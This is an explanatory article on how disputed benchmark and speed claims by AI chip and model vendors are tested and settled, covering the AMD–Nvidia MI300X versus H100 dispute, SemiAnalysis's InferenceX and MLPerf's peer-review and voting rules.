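# How disputed performance and safety claims by AI vendors are settled

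## What AI vendors dispute and who decides

Companies that make AI chips and models publish test results for their own products, such as how fast a chip runs, how many exam questions a model gets right, and how rarely it helps with something dangerous. Buyers, investors and governments rely on these figures, but most of them cannot repeat the tests. Rivals and researchers contest many of the results. Some of these are false, while others are accurate but don't support everything the company concludes from them. No single body is responsible for deciding which are which.

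In April 2026, OpenAI could truthfully advertise the model that gets the most facts right, and Anthropic could use the same test to advertise a model much less prone to making them up. On that test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Its "hallucination rate" was 86%, against 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, the independent testing firm that wrote the test. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. So out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got 57 right and about 37 wrong, and it refused or partly answered about 6.

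OpenAI is the *vendor* in this example: a company that sells or releases an AI chip, system or model and publishes results for it. AA-Omniscience is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Artificial Analysis is the *benchmark owner*, the body that writes the benchmark, holds its hidden questions and publishes official scores. (Usage varies. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union prefer the word "evaluation" for the same thing in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).)

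The *harness*, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that sets a model's prompts, tools and memory between steps during a test. When Artificial Analysis compared coding agents in September 2026, it ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inside OpenAI's own coding program, Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 inside Anthropic's Claude Code. Both scored 62, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Each score measures the model and its harness together.

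A *held-out set* is a set of test questions that the owner keeps from vendors so that nobody can train or tune a model on them. AA-Omniscience has both public and private questions, which makes it possible to check for leakage, because a model trained on the public questions should do better on those. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models and found that they averaged only 0.2 points lower on the public questions. The two sets of scores also correlated at 0.991, so it is unlikely that the average hides a single model that had trained on the public questions.

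A *self-reported score* is a result that a vendor measures and publishes for its own product. The launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes several, among them 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. A *verified result* is one that the benchmark owner has measured itself or reviewed under its rules. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests for AI hardware, uses its trademark to enforce this distinction. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that runs an MLPerf test but skips the review to print the word "unverified" next to every score. A *reproduction* is a repeat of a measurement by someone other than the party that first reported it. A reviewer may verify a result from its paperwork without repeating the measurement, and an outsider who reproduces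 a score may have no authority to make it official.

### Four kinds of dispute

The simplest disputes are about whether the vendor ran the test as it described. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models run on different benchmarks. Critics had already accused Meta in 2025 of using specialised variants to climb a leaderboard, and perhaps of training on test questions. Meta disputed this, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Outsiders can often settle such a dispute by rerunning the test if the vendor has released the model it tested and published the settings. They cannot do so if the vendor never released the variant that scored well.

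Sometimes both sides accept a measurement but dispute whether the comparison was fair. Nvidia reported in 2025 that its GB200 NVL72 system had up to 30 times the throughput of an older H200 system on one MLPerf test. The new system contains 72 chips, as AIwire (2025) noted, and the old one, judging by its name (NVL8), contains eight, so the gain per chip is up to about 3.3 times. Nvidia has a reason to compare whole systems, because it links the 72 chips to act as one large processor and some customers buy whole racks. But a customer choosing between chips needs the per-chip figure. MLCommons' guidelines allow the larger ratio but require anyone who compares MLPerf results to state a difference in chip count in the main text, table or figure, so that readers can calculate the per-chip gain. MLCommons also restricts comparisons on its safety benchmark, AILuminate, to official results from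 the same version and language.

Even a fair comparison based on sound measurements can test the wrong ability, which researchers call a problem of construct validity. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared the work of the same developers on older and newer Anthropic models. The newer models had self-reported scores 5 to 18 points higher on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, but the developers' seven-day merge rate, which tracks the code changes that projects accept, did not rise. Merged code is also a proxy, and the paper acknowledges that its estimates are too small if differences between models show up mainly when someone else reviews the work. Still, a vendor that advertises a model as "better at coding" because of an 18-point gain should give customers further evidence.

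*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes how benchmark scores turn into broader advertising claims, using the published descriptions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder as its example. SWE-bench, on which SWE-Bench Pro builds, tests whether a model can resolve reported issues in existing software. Vendors generalise from that score to general coding ability, and readers of the technical report then generalise further. The paper calls the result a "meaning gap".

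Vendors also leave some results unpublished. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) observes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came with no scores for MMLU or MATH-500, two older benchmarks of general knowledge and mathematics. These omissions have an innocent explanation, since the best models all score so high on these tests that the results no longer separate them. The paper adds that a vendor may also leave out a benchmark because of cost, strategy or market position, and outsiders usually cannot tell which reason applies.

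### Why an accurate self-reported score is weak evidence

Omission matters even if a reader trusts every published number, because the vendor chooses the test and settings and sees the result before deciding whether to publish it. *GardenBench* (2026) describes vendors publishing the benchmarks on which their models do well and leaving weaker results undisclosed.

Some invented numbers show how much this can cost. Suppose a vendor can run twenty benchmarks against a rival, and its model is the worse one, with a 20% chance of winning each. If the wins are independent, the chance of at least one win is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. A better model, with an 80% chance on each benchmark, is practically certain to win at least one. A reader who sees one winning score therefore learns almost nothing about which model the vendor has, because the score was nearly as likely either way. Had the vendor named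 a single benchmark beforehand and promised to publish whatever came out, a win would have been four times as likely from the better model as from the worse. The score itself could be identical in the two cases. (Real benchmarks are correlated, so a poor model can't count on finding a win somewhere, and specialists notice when the usual tests are missing. The true effect is milder than this, but it runs in the same direction.)

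Vendors also choose the settings for their tests. Results depend on the prompts, the harness, how the tester samples answers and how much computing power the model may use per question. Vendors differ widely in how much of this they disclose, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. GPT-5.5, for example, came with five levels of reasoning effort. At the medium level, it matched Claude Opus 4.7's maximum setting on Artificial Analysis' main index, and running the whole index cost about $1,200, compared with $4,800 for Claude.

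Some favourable test settings are legitimate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to score all outputs by the same criteria but allows different prompts, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do. A vendor knows its own model best and may well produce the most accurate estimate of its upper limit. But a reader can't tell whether a high score comes from good knowledge of the model or from a long search for the luckiest configuration. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* points out that model announcements also don't give confidence intervals for their gains.

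Vendors differ widely in the benchmarks they choose to report. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases from 2025. The releases came from 11 vendors: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers read press releases and company blogs, where the public sees vendors' claims, and left out the longer technical documents. They found 231 different benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one vendor's announcements and 89 (38.5%) in only one release.

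The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. It consists of thirty problems from an American school mathematics competition. (The paper elsewhere describes GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the most common, but its own ranking puts it second.) The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% of the announcements and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

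These figures don't prove cherry-picking. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025 and had little time to spread, and a vendor with a video model needs different tests from one with a chatbot. Most of the announcements (74.5%) did cite at least one of the five most popular benchmarks of general knowledge. Outside those five, though, a buyer comparing two announcements will often find no benchmark that appears in both.

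Even when vendors use the same benchmark, they don't agree on what it measures. LiveCodeBench was built to test programming, yet only 53.7% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues examined presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Vendors also helped write 36 of the benchmarks on which they then reported their own models' results, and OpenAI alone created ten of the benchmarks it highlighted.

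Vendors kept citing benchmarks with known faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that benchmark came after that report.

None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety or bias, but the study left out model cards, where vendors usually put safety results. A single author sorted the benchmarks into categories, which could affect the study's claims about subject matter but not its counts of overlap.

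### Who can decide

Six sorts of body can rule on a disputed claim, and their powers differ a good deal.

- A committee of competitors, such as an MLPerf working group, can vote on whether a published claim breaks the benchmark's rules, with penalties that run from a takedown within three business days to a ban on future submissions.
- A benchmark owner can measure the product itself, refuse to list a score, or change the test.
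- An outside evaluator, meaning an organisation that tests vendors' products and is not itself the vendor, can publish a competing number for any product it can get access to.
- A scientific journal can correct or retract a paper, but it has no hold over a press release.
- A government institute can test a product and publish the result with official standing, often without any power to make the vendor cooperate.
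- A court or regulator can compel a vendor to hand over documents and can impose penalties, provided that the claim falls under some law.

Lack of access limits most of these bodies more than lack of skill. Artificial Analysis could publish its GPT-5.5 results at launch because OpenAI had let it test the model early. Stanford HAI notes documented cases in which models did worse in independent tests than in their developers' reports. In the United States, the standards agency NIST runs a programme that avoids the problem of leaked questions by testing AI models on data their developers cannot see, but vendors have to volunteer. NIST reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model weights anyone can download. The center's draft guidance on benchmarks is voluntary too, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated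 Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The European Union goes further on paper, with a code of practice for general-purpose AI that requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

Benchmark owners can change their tests without anyone's permission, and a change can reverse a verdict. Artificial Analysis first reported that GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks (OODA Loop, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*). Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of the index on September 4, 2026. Five days later it put Astra 6 points ahead of Sol, most likely because the mix of tests had changed. If nobody requires them to state the index version, OpenAI could accurately quote the second comparison and a rival the first.

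## Stating a claim so that it can be tested

Nobody can test the claim "our chip is faster" as it stands. A rival who measures the opposite may have used a different model or different software, and then both companies can be right. A testable claim fixes every condition that could change the result. In December 2023, for example, AMD (2023) claimed a "2.1x" advantage for its MI300X chip over Nvidia's H100. With the conditions from AMD's endnotes written in, the claim becomes:

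*On Llama 2 70B, with 2,048 input tokens, 128 output tokens and a batch size of 1, a server with eight H100s takes 2.1 times as long to finish an answer as a server with eight MI300Xs. Both servers use the vLLM library and the FP16 number format. The times are medians from AMD's own tests as of December 14, 2023.*

An engineer with both servers could now try to disprove this claim, but would need AMD's help because AMD ran its chips on a pre-release version of their software.

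- The workload is the job that the chips do. Here it is *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer requests, and the model is Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.
- Engineers count input and output length in *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A chip processes the whole input at once, which mainly takes computing power. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the usual limit there is memory bandwidth, or how fast the chip can fetch data from its memory. A test with long inputs and short answers can therefore favour one chip, and the reverse test the other.
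- The number format sets how precisely the chip stores each number. FP16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8. FP8 needs half the memory and runs faster on chips that support it, but the rounding can make a model's answers worse.
- The software library runs the model on the chip. vLLM is open source and works on both companies' chips, while TensorRT-LLM is Nvidia's own. The version matters too, since an update can make the same chip much faster within weeks. (AMD and Nvidia both gave their vLLM version as "v.02.2.2", presumably a slip for 0.2.2.)
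- Batch size is the number of requests that the chips process together. At a batch size of 1, each request has the whole server to itself.
- The number of chips has to match, or the reader needs both numbers, as with Nvidia's 30-fold gain from a system with nine times as many chips. Power limits can also differ.
- *Latency* is the time that one request takes from start to finish, and *throughput* is the amount of work that the server completes per second for all its users.

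The last distinction can change a result the most. Nvidia reported that a server with eight H100s answered a single Llama 2 request in 1.7 seconds, or about 0.6 requests per second. When Nvidia allowed 2.5 seconds for each answer, the server could process requests in batches (the published command uses a batch size of 14) and finished more than five per second, over eight times as many.

A speed claim also needs an accuracy check, because a faulty set-up can run fast and still produce wrong answers. *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reported that a quarter of the tested models failed accuracy tests on AMD's chips.

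A vendor can state all of this and still pick an unusual workload. When AMD launched the MI300X on December 6, 2023, its press release advertised up to 1.6 times the H100's throughput on BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. AMD (2023) gave the conditions in a footnote: eight chips on each side, 1,948 input tokens, 100 output tokens and a batch size tuned separately for each system. Patel and Nishball (2023), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, recognised the choice of test as a familiar trick in *AMD MI300 Performance*. BLOOM fills more than 350 of the 640 gigabytes of memory in an H100 server, and long inputs take up much of the rest, so the server can handle only a few requests at a time. The MI300X server has 1.5 terabytes and can run much larger batches. Patel and Nishball considered the advantage real but called the test an edge case. They needed AMD's published conditions to work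 this out, because the 1.6x figure alone would not have been enough.

### The dispute over Llama 2 70B

AMD's other main claim at the launch was that eight MI300Xs ran Llama 2 70B 1.4 times as fast as eight H100s. Nvidia objected that AMD had tested the H100 without Nvidia's optimised software, and published its own measurements. AMD replied on December 15. Every test in the exchange used eight chips, 2,048 input tokens and 128 output tokens, but the companies changed most of the other conditions.

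| Round | Claim | MI300X set-up | H100 set-up | What the vendor compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AMD | MI300X is 1.4 times as fast | vLLM, FP16 | vLLM, FP16 | Latency, batch 1 |
| 2. Nvidia | H100 is twice as fast as AMD had shown | None | TensorRT-LLM with FP8, against vLLM | Requests per second, batch 1 |
| 2. Nvidia | H100 is 47% faster than MI300X | Inferred from AMD's 1.4x | TensorRT-LLM, FP8 | Requests per second, batch 1 |
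| 2. Nvidia | H100 completes over five requests per second | None | TensorRT-LLM, FP8 | Throughput at a fixed response time of 2.5 seconds |
| 3. AMD | MI300X is 2.1 times as fast | vLLM, FP16, newer software | vLLM, FP16 | Latency, batch 1 |
| 3. AMD | MI300X is 1.3 times as fast | vLLM, FP16, newer software | TensorRT-LLM, FP16 | Latency, batch 1 |
| 3. AMD | MI300X keeps an advantage (no ratio in the text) | vLLM, FP16, newer software | TensorRT-LLM, FP8 | Latency, batch 1 |

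Nvidia wrote that the H100, "if benchmarked properly, is 2x faster", without saying faster than what. Tom's Hardware took this to mean twice as fast as the MI300X in the full headline of *Nvidia is firing back at AMD, claims Nvidia H100 Is 2X faster*. But Nvidia's figures support a factor of two only over the H100 result that AMD had shown. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Fires Back At AMD, Claims H100 AI GPU Delivers 47% Faster*, separated the two comparisons and put the H100's lead over the MI300X at 47%. Nvidia had not tested an MI300X. It estimated that chip's performance by running the H100 with vLLM, as AMD's footnote described, and applying AMD's claimed speedup to the result.

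AMD's and Nvidia's ratios can all be true. At batch size 1, Tom's Hardware reports 1.7 seconds for the H100 with TensorRT-LLM and 2.5 seconds for the MI300X, a ratio of about 1.47, which matches Nvidia's claim of a 47% advantage. If AMD's original claim of a 1.4x advantage over the H100 with vLLM was right, that H100 set-up took about 3.5 seconds, about twice as long as with TensorRT-LLM. AMD then updated its software and reported a 2.1x advantage over the H100 with vLLM. If that set-up still took 3.5 seconds, the MI300X now took about 1.7 seconds, the same as Nvidia's best result.

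By the same arithmetic, AMD's 1.3x lead over TensorRT-LLM implies about 2.2 seconds for the H100, which AMD had run at FP16. In AMD's final comparison, the H100 ran at FP8, as Nvidia recommended, and returned to about 1.7 seconds, which eliminated AMD's lead. These figures are rough because each company used its own machines and they ran different versions of TensorRT-LLM. AMD described the final result first as "a performance advantage" and a few lines later as "comparable", which fits better. So Nvidia's 47% may have been correct for AMD's November software, but it was out of date by December 15. The claims that the MI300X is faster and that the H100 is faster conflict only if they leave out the test conditions.

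AMD objected that Nvidia's test used TensorRT-LLM instead of vLLM, compared FP8 on Nvidia's chip with FP16 on AMD's, and turned AMD's latency ratios into throughput. Whether the first two objections matter depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer who has already chosen vLLM needs a test that uses it on both chips. Most other buyers want to know how fast each chip can run while still giving accurate answers, and for them Nvidia was right to use its own library. AMD seems to have accepted this later. In a footnote to *A New Standard in AI Performance*, AMD compares its MI325X running vLLM with Nvidia's H200 running TensorRT-LLM, and states that the power limit was 1,000 watts for its own chip and 700 for Nvidia's.

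The third objection is weak at batch size 1, where requests per second equal one divided by the latency, but it is stronger for the results at a fixed response time. Nvidia plotted the H100's batched throughput on the same chart as an MI300X figure for single requests, and a reader on Nvidia's developer forum objected that this was even more misleading. The reader asked for a fixed-response-time measurement of AMD's chip or a separate chart. Nvidia had no such measurement, and AMD did not supply one in its reply.

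No independent body ruled on the dispute between AMD and Nvidia, because the companies had run their own tests outside MLPerf and its reviewers had no submission to examine. Tom's Hardware reported AMD's reply in *AMD strikes back at Nvidia with new MI300X benchmarks* and left it to Nvidia to decide how to respond.

### What later tests found

The two chips were first tested under common rules in August 2024, when AMD entered the MI300X in an MLPerf round. AIwire's *AMD Achieves Strong MLPerf Inference Results with Instinct MI300X GPUs* (2024), written by AMD staff, describes the conditions. AMD ran Llama 2 70B at FP8, with up to 1,024 tokens each of input and output, and had to keep 99.9% of the model's original accuracy. In the "server" test, the first token had to arrive within 2 seconds and each later token within 200 milliseconds. The "offline" test had no such limits.

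In the server test, eight MI300Xs produced 21,028 tokens per second and eight H100s produced 21,605, according to TechSpot. The offline figures were 23,514 and 24,525. AMD described its system as within 2–3% of Nvidia's in both tests, but the offline gap was about 4%. With a newer AMD host processor, not yet on sale, the MI300X system was 2% ahead in the server test and 2% behind offline.

These results support neither company's larger claims from 2023. They also show that specifications do little to settle which chip is faster. According to The Next Platform's *The First AI Benchmarks Pitting AMD Against Nvidia*, the MI300X's theoretical peak speed is 32% higher than the H100's, and less mature software may explain why the AMD chip did not outperform it. AMD submitted results for only one of the several models MLPerf offers.

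Chen and colleagues then spent six months testing several models and combinations of input and output length for SemiAnalysis. They measured throughput as the number of simultaneous users rose, which gave a curve for each chip instead of a single score. On Llama 3 70B at FP16, the H100 beat the MI300X in chat-like tests (1,000 tokens in, 1,000 out) when users needed quick answers, but fell far behind when the answers were 4,000 tokens long. In tests resembling document summarisation (4,000 tokens in, 1,000 out), the H100 overtook the MI300X once users could wait more than 30 seconds. On the larger Llama 3 405B, the MI300X won. The better chip overall would depend on the customer's mix of work.

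Which company was cheaper also depended on whether the customer bought or rented the chips. Chen and colleagues found that either Nvidia or AMD could be cheaper for firms that buy chips. For firms that rent them for less than six months, Nvidia was always cheaper, because more than a hundred cloud companies competed to rent out its chips and only a handful offered AMD's.

Six cloud companies lent the machines for this study, and engineers from AMD and Nvidia supplied the best settings they knew. SemiAnalysis depended on these engineers because the libraries have too many settings for an outsider to try every combination. It also gave the vendors several chances to improve their results. AMD repeatedly asked SemiAnalysis to turn on features it had just written, and both vendors asked for complete reruns after machines from different clouds gave different speeds. Each run took 60 to 120 hours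 for one type of chip, while the libraries changed almost weekly. For an earlier study of training speed, SemiAnalysis (2024) had sent both companies its code and results with a firmer limit of ten days to comment.

### InferenceX

Because results went out of date so quickly, SemiAnalysis launched a public benchmark in October 2025 that it keeps running. It was first called InferenceMAX and is now InferenceX. At first, SemiAnalysis tested every combination of chip, model and software each night. The number of combinations grew too large, so it now reruns a test only when someone changes the set-up, for example with a new software release.

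SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains how to trace a result. A script in a public code repository specifies the exact software and command for each one. The tests run on real chips, their logs are streamed publicly, and each point on the charts links to the run that produced it. The logs stay online for 90 days, and the results remain after that. Reproducing a result requires the same hardware.

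Nvidia provides much of that hardware. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) thank the company for access to its newest systems and to servers with every type of chip it had made in the previous four years. A full run uses nearly 1,000 chips. Engineers from Nvidia and AMD help tune the set-ups by improving the library, changing how the model is split across chips, or adjusting how requests are grouped. Each tuned set-up then goes through a new public run. Representative set-ups also get an accuracy check, which for now uses an easy set of school mathematics problems.

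The workload itself cannot be changed. In AgentX, the part of InferenceX that imitates coding agents, every valid run must keep the recorded pauses between requests, produce answers of the set length and last at least 15 minutes. Nvidia maintains the program that sends these requests, but its code is open. The older tests use random text and don't let chips reuse earlier work, so Patel and colleagues treat the results as a lower limit on real performance. They also warn against comparing AMD's recent results with many from before January 2026, when AMD was still using private versions of its software.

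The two chips from the 2023 dispute are close at most speeds in InferenceX's current figures. SemiAnalysis tests them on Llama 3.3 70B at FP8, with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The first column below shows the tokens per second each user receives.

| Speed per user | H100, tokens per second per chip | MI300X, tokens per second per chip | H100, cost per million tokens | MI300X, cost per million tokens |
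|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1,848 | 1,787 | $0.176 | $0.148 |
| 58 | 1,171 | 1,144 | $0.277 | $0.231 |
| 78 | 877 | 688 | $0.370 | $0.383 |

The H100 is 2–3% faster at the two lower speeds and 27% faster at the highest, but the MI300X is cheaper at all but the highest. These figures can't show who was right in 2023, because the model, the lengths and the software have all changed. Newer chips now outperform both. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H200 vs MI300X* reports 89% more throughput for the H200 than for the MI300X at 32 tokens per second per user, and AMD's MI355X has more than twice the H100's throughput at 38.

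Even a percentage needs a stated base. SemiAnalysis describes the MI355X as "78% cheaper" than the H100, at $0.10 per million tokens against $0.18. The H100 costs about 78% more than the MI355X, but choosing the MI355X saves about 44%.

Vendors can also drop a result's test conditions when they advertise it. On February 16, 2026, the day the second version of InferenceX came out, Nvidia published a blog post with "up to 50x Better Performance" in its headline, as listed in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX™ In the Media*. In the same data, Patel and colleagues found that Nvidia's GB300 system had up to 100 times the H100's throughput if it used a 4-bit number format against the H100's FP8, and up to 65 times if both used FP8. Measured in tokens per dollar, the newer generation's advantage was 65 times at 116 tokens per second per user but 9.7 times at 40, so the smaller figure is the relevant one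 for a company that serves its users at 40 tokens per second.

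## How MLPerf lets competitors review each other's hardware results

A company that enters an MLPerf round must give its code and logs to all the other entrants, who have a week to object to anything that breaks the rules. They then spend two more weeks settling the objections, by vote if necessary, before MLCommons publishes any results. By contrast, when AMD and Nvidia published rival speed claims in December 2023, neither had to let the other inspect its tests first.

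MLCommons has more than 130 members, and MLPerf dates from 2018, according to Kim in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show*. MLPerf's two main data-centre suites are *MLPerf Training*, which measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, and *MLPerf Inference*, which measures inference speed. MLCommons aims for two rounds of each per year. In 2026 it published Inference results in April and September and Training results in June and November.

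MLCommons sets out the review process in its submission rules. The deadlines, votes and thresholds in this section come from the May 2024 version, which members can amend between rounds.

### Divisions and categories

An organisation submitting results first chooses a division. In the *Closed division*, it must use the same model as MLCommons' reference implementation, the sample program that defines the test, but it may rewrite the program to suit its own chips. For example, it may change the batch size and the number format, but not the number of layers in the model or the random order of the data, according to 2021 slides by David Kanter, the founder and head of MLPerf. In the *Open division*, it may use a different model or retrain the original. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes only the Closed division as an "apples-to-apples" comparison.

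Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) used the Open division in June 2026 to show how much training settings matter. On one rack of Nvidia GB300 chips, it cut the training time for Llama 3.1 405B from 475 minutes to 158 by shortening the initial warm-up phase, and to 50 by also using smaller batches, as it explains in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*. Anyone who compared the 50 minutes with a rival's Closed result would credit HPE's rack with a nearly tenfold gain that came entirely from the settings.

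MLCommons also sorts results by whether customers can get the system.

- *Available* systems are on sale or for rent. At least one outside customer must already have received or rented one, and others must be able to order it.
- *Preview* systems are not on sale yet, but the submitter commits to entering them as Available in a later round, usually the next one.
- *Research, Development or Internal* systems are everything else, such as prototypes and machines that a company uses only itself.

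AMD's 2024 result for the MI300X with an unreleased host processor is the kind of entry that the Preview category exists for.

### What a submitter hands over

A submission contains a description of the hardware and software, the benchmark code, the scripts that set up and run it, and the result logs. In an Inference round, the logs must come from MLCommons' load generator, a program that sends requests to the system and times the answers. MLCommons releases the program's random seeds only a week before the deadline, which makes it hard to tune a system to a known sequence of requests. Submitters that convert the model to a less precise number format must also explain in writing how they did it.

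Submitters must also run compliance tests for most Closed Inference benchmarks. TEST01 samples the system's answers during the timed run to catch systems that skip work. TEST04 checks for stored answers to repeated requests, and TEST05 repeats the run with different random seeds. The 2024 rules required fewer of these tests for the newer models, with one for Llama 2 70B and none for GPT-J or the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. If a test finds a possible problem, the submitter must explain it to the reviewers.

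The reviewers work mainly from these files. The schedule also includes a deadline for audit results, but the submission rules do not state how many systems an auditor examines.

For an Available system, outsiders must be able to get all the software needed to reproduce the result. The submitter can include it, point to an exact version in a public repository, or name a released program that customers can download or buy. Preview and Research submitters may use private software and identify it only by a checksum, a short code computed from a file. Reviewers can later use the checksum to confirm that two files are identical, but they can't learn from it what the software does.

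Members have argued about whether this is too lenient. Dilip Sequeira of Nvidia proposed that a Research entry on hardware already on sale should come with software that an expert could download and install. Google objected to the work of packaging its complex internal software. Kanter pointed out that MLCommons had designed the category for results that outsiders cannot reproduce, such as those from internal prototypes, and he opposed adding more types of results. The discussion, in MLCommons' *Address issue #122 according to Inf WG discussion*, ran into 2023 and ended with a plan to review the Preview and Research rules. The 2024 rules still accepted a checksum, so a Research result can be verified, in MLCommons' sense, even though nobody outside the company can repeat it.

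### A round from submission to publication

Submitters register at least eight weeks before the deadline. MLCommons also has them run a checking program on their files. The rules include a sample schedule of just under four weeks for the steps that follow.

1. **Submission.** Every submitter uploads its files by 1 p.m. Pacific time on a Friday. Half an hour later, all of them receive a summary of the results.
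2. **Objections.** During the first week, submitters can read all the code and logs, which the public cannot yet see. An *objection* is a formal complaint that a submitted result breaks a stated rule. It must cite the rule, the offending lines of code and, where relevant, the lines of the reference implementation that they fail to match. Other submitters can add their names to it. If all the objectors withdraw their names by Friday, the objection lapses.
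3. **Response.** On Monday of the second week, the accused submitters reply. The review committee settles the easy cases on Tuesday, asks for more information about the hard ones, and decides those on Thursday.
4. **Fix.** A submitter that admits the fault, or loses the decision, corrects its code and asks the objector to confirm the fix. If the objector is not satisfied, the committee decides. It can accept the fix, or ask the submitter to move the result to the Open division or withdraw it. The last chance to withdraw any result is on Wednesday of the third week.
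5. **Publication.** On Wednesday of the fourth week, MLCommons releases all the results at once, together with the code.

In Training rounds, a submitter may also borrow settings from another entry if it declares this at the start of the third week. A company with a fast system can therefore avoid losing to a rival just because the rival found better settings.

Each submitter must review the results of at least one other. MLCommons ranks submitters by their number of results and pairs them off from the top, so the two with the most results review each other. The pairing doesn't depend on who competes with whom, so a chipmaker may be paired with a company that sells servers with its chips. But a rival can object to any entry, including those it wasn't assigned to review. Under the rules, submitters are "not to litigate details in an effort to disqualify competitors", and are asked to talk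 to each other before they turn to the committee.

### How the committee votes

The review committee consists of representatives of every submitter, the chairs of the relevant working groups, and MLCommons' executive director and board president. It tries to reach what the rules call "grudging consensus". If that fails, the submitters vote, and each organisation has one vote however many results it entered.

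A simple majority decides between two options. With three or more, such as accepting a fix, moving the result to the Open division or withdrawing it, the committee compares the options in pairs. An option that beats each of the others wins. If none does, the option whose worst defeat is the smallest wins.

Non-submitters vote only to break a tie. The tie-breaking vote goes first to a review chair who has not submitted to the round, then to working group chairs who have not submitted. If none of them can or will vote, a random number generator breaks the tie.

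Submitters may vote on objections to their own results. MLCommons calls this principle "balance of interests", as opposed to avoiding conflicts of interest, and justifies it on the grounds that the committee includes competitors. If the submitter had to abstain, rivals who stand to gain from a successful objection could still vote. Excluding those rivals as well would remove many of the people best able to judge the code.

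The balance of interests depends on which organisations enter. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026) lists 24, of which four (AMD, Google, Intel and Nvidia) design AI chips and fifteen mainly build servers or rent out computing power. A dispute between AMD and Nvidia would thus be decided largely by their customers. Several of these sell both companies' chips and have some reason to be fair to each. But members vote openly within the committee, so Nvidia's staff would see if a server maker that depends on the company for scarce chips voted against it. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has ever swayed a vote.

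A two-thirds majority can set the rules aside entirely or exclude an entry it considers deceptive or of no interest to the community. With 24 submitters, that takes 16 votes.

The committee has had to vote on missed deadlines. The rules allow a "strictly enforced" grace period of one hour, or up to 72 hours after an event like a blizzard. In MLCommons' *Late submissions restricted to only extraordinary circumstances*, a public discussion from 2022, Sequeira recalled that the members wrote these limits after one late entry led to an "extremely contentious" review. Some submitters were late in the August 2022 round, and the committee voted again. Arjun Suresh, who attended the meetings, explained that most submitters hadn't known about the one-hour limit and that people rarely vote to enforce a rule they have never heard of. Sequeira replied that everyone must read the rules, and that the late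 submitters had all belonged to the working group when it debated the deadline.

Neither of them gave the result of the vote, but Suresh worried that future late submitters would cite it, which suggests that the committee let the entries in. In theory, committee decisions set no precedents, and members are supposed to write any lesson into the rules instead. Suresh doubted that this would stop anyone from citing the vote, and asked whether it was fair to hold a vote for one late submitter and refuse the next. He and Sequeira agreed on a narrow exception for companies that could not upload their files because of a bug in MLCommons' checking program, but the 2024 rules do not include it.

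### How large a fault has to be

Suppose a submitter reports 100,000 queries per second, but a fault in its code makes the system look faster than it is. The consequences depend on the size of the fault and when somebody finds it.

| Speed lost by fixing the fault | Corrected result | Found during the review | Found after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 98,500 | The committee may waive the fix | 100,000 stands |
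| 3% | 97,000 | The submitter must fix the fault, move to Open or withdraw | 100,000 stands |
| 6% | 94,000 | The submitter must fix the fault, move to Open or withdraw | The result is non-compliant |

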